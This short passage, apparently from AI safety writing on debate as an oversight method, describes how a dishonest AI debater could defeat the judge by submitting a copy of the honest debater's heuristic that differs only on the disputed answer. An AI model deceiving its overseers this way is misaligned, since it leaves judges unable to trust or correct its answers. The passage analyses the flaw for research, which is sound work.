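A dishonest debater could exploit this by submitting a copy of the honest debater's heuristic that differs only in its answer to the disputed question. To choose between the two heuristics, the judge would have to find out the answer to that question, which the debate was supposed to settle.
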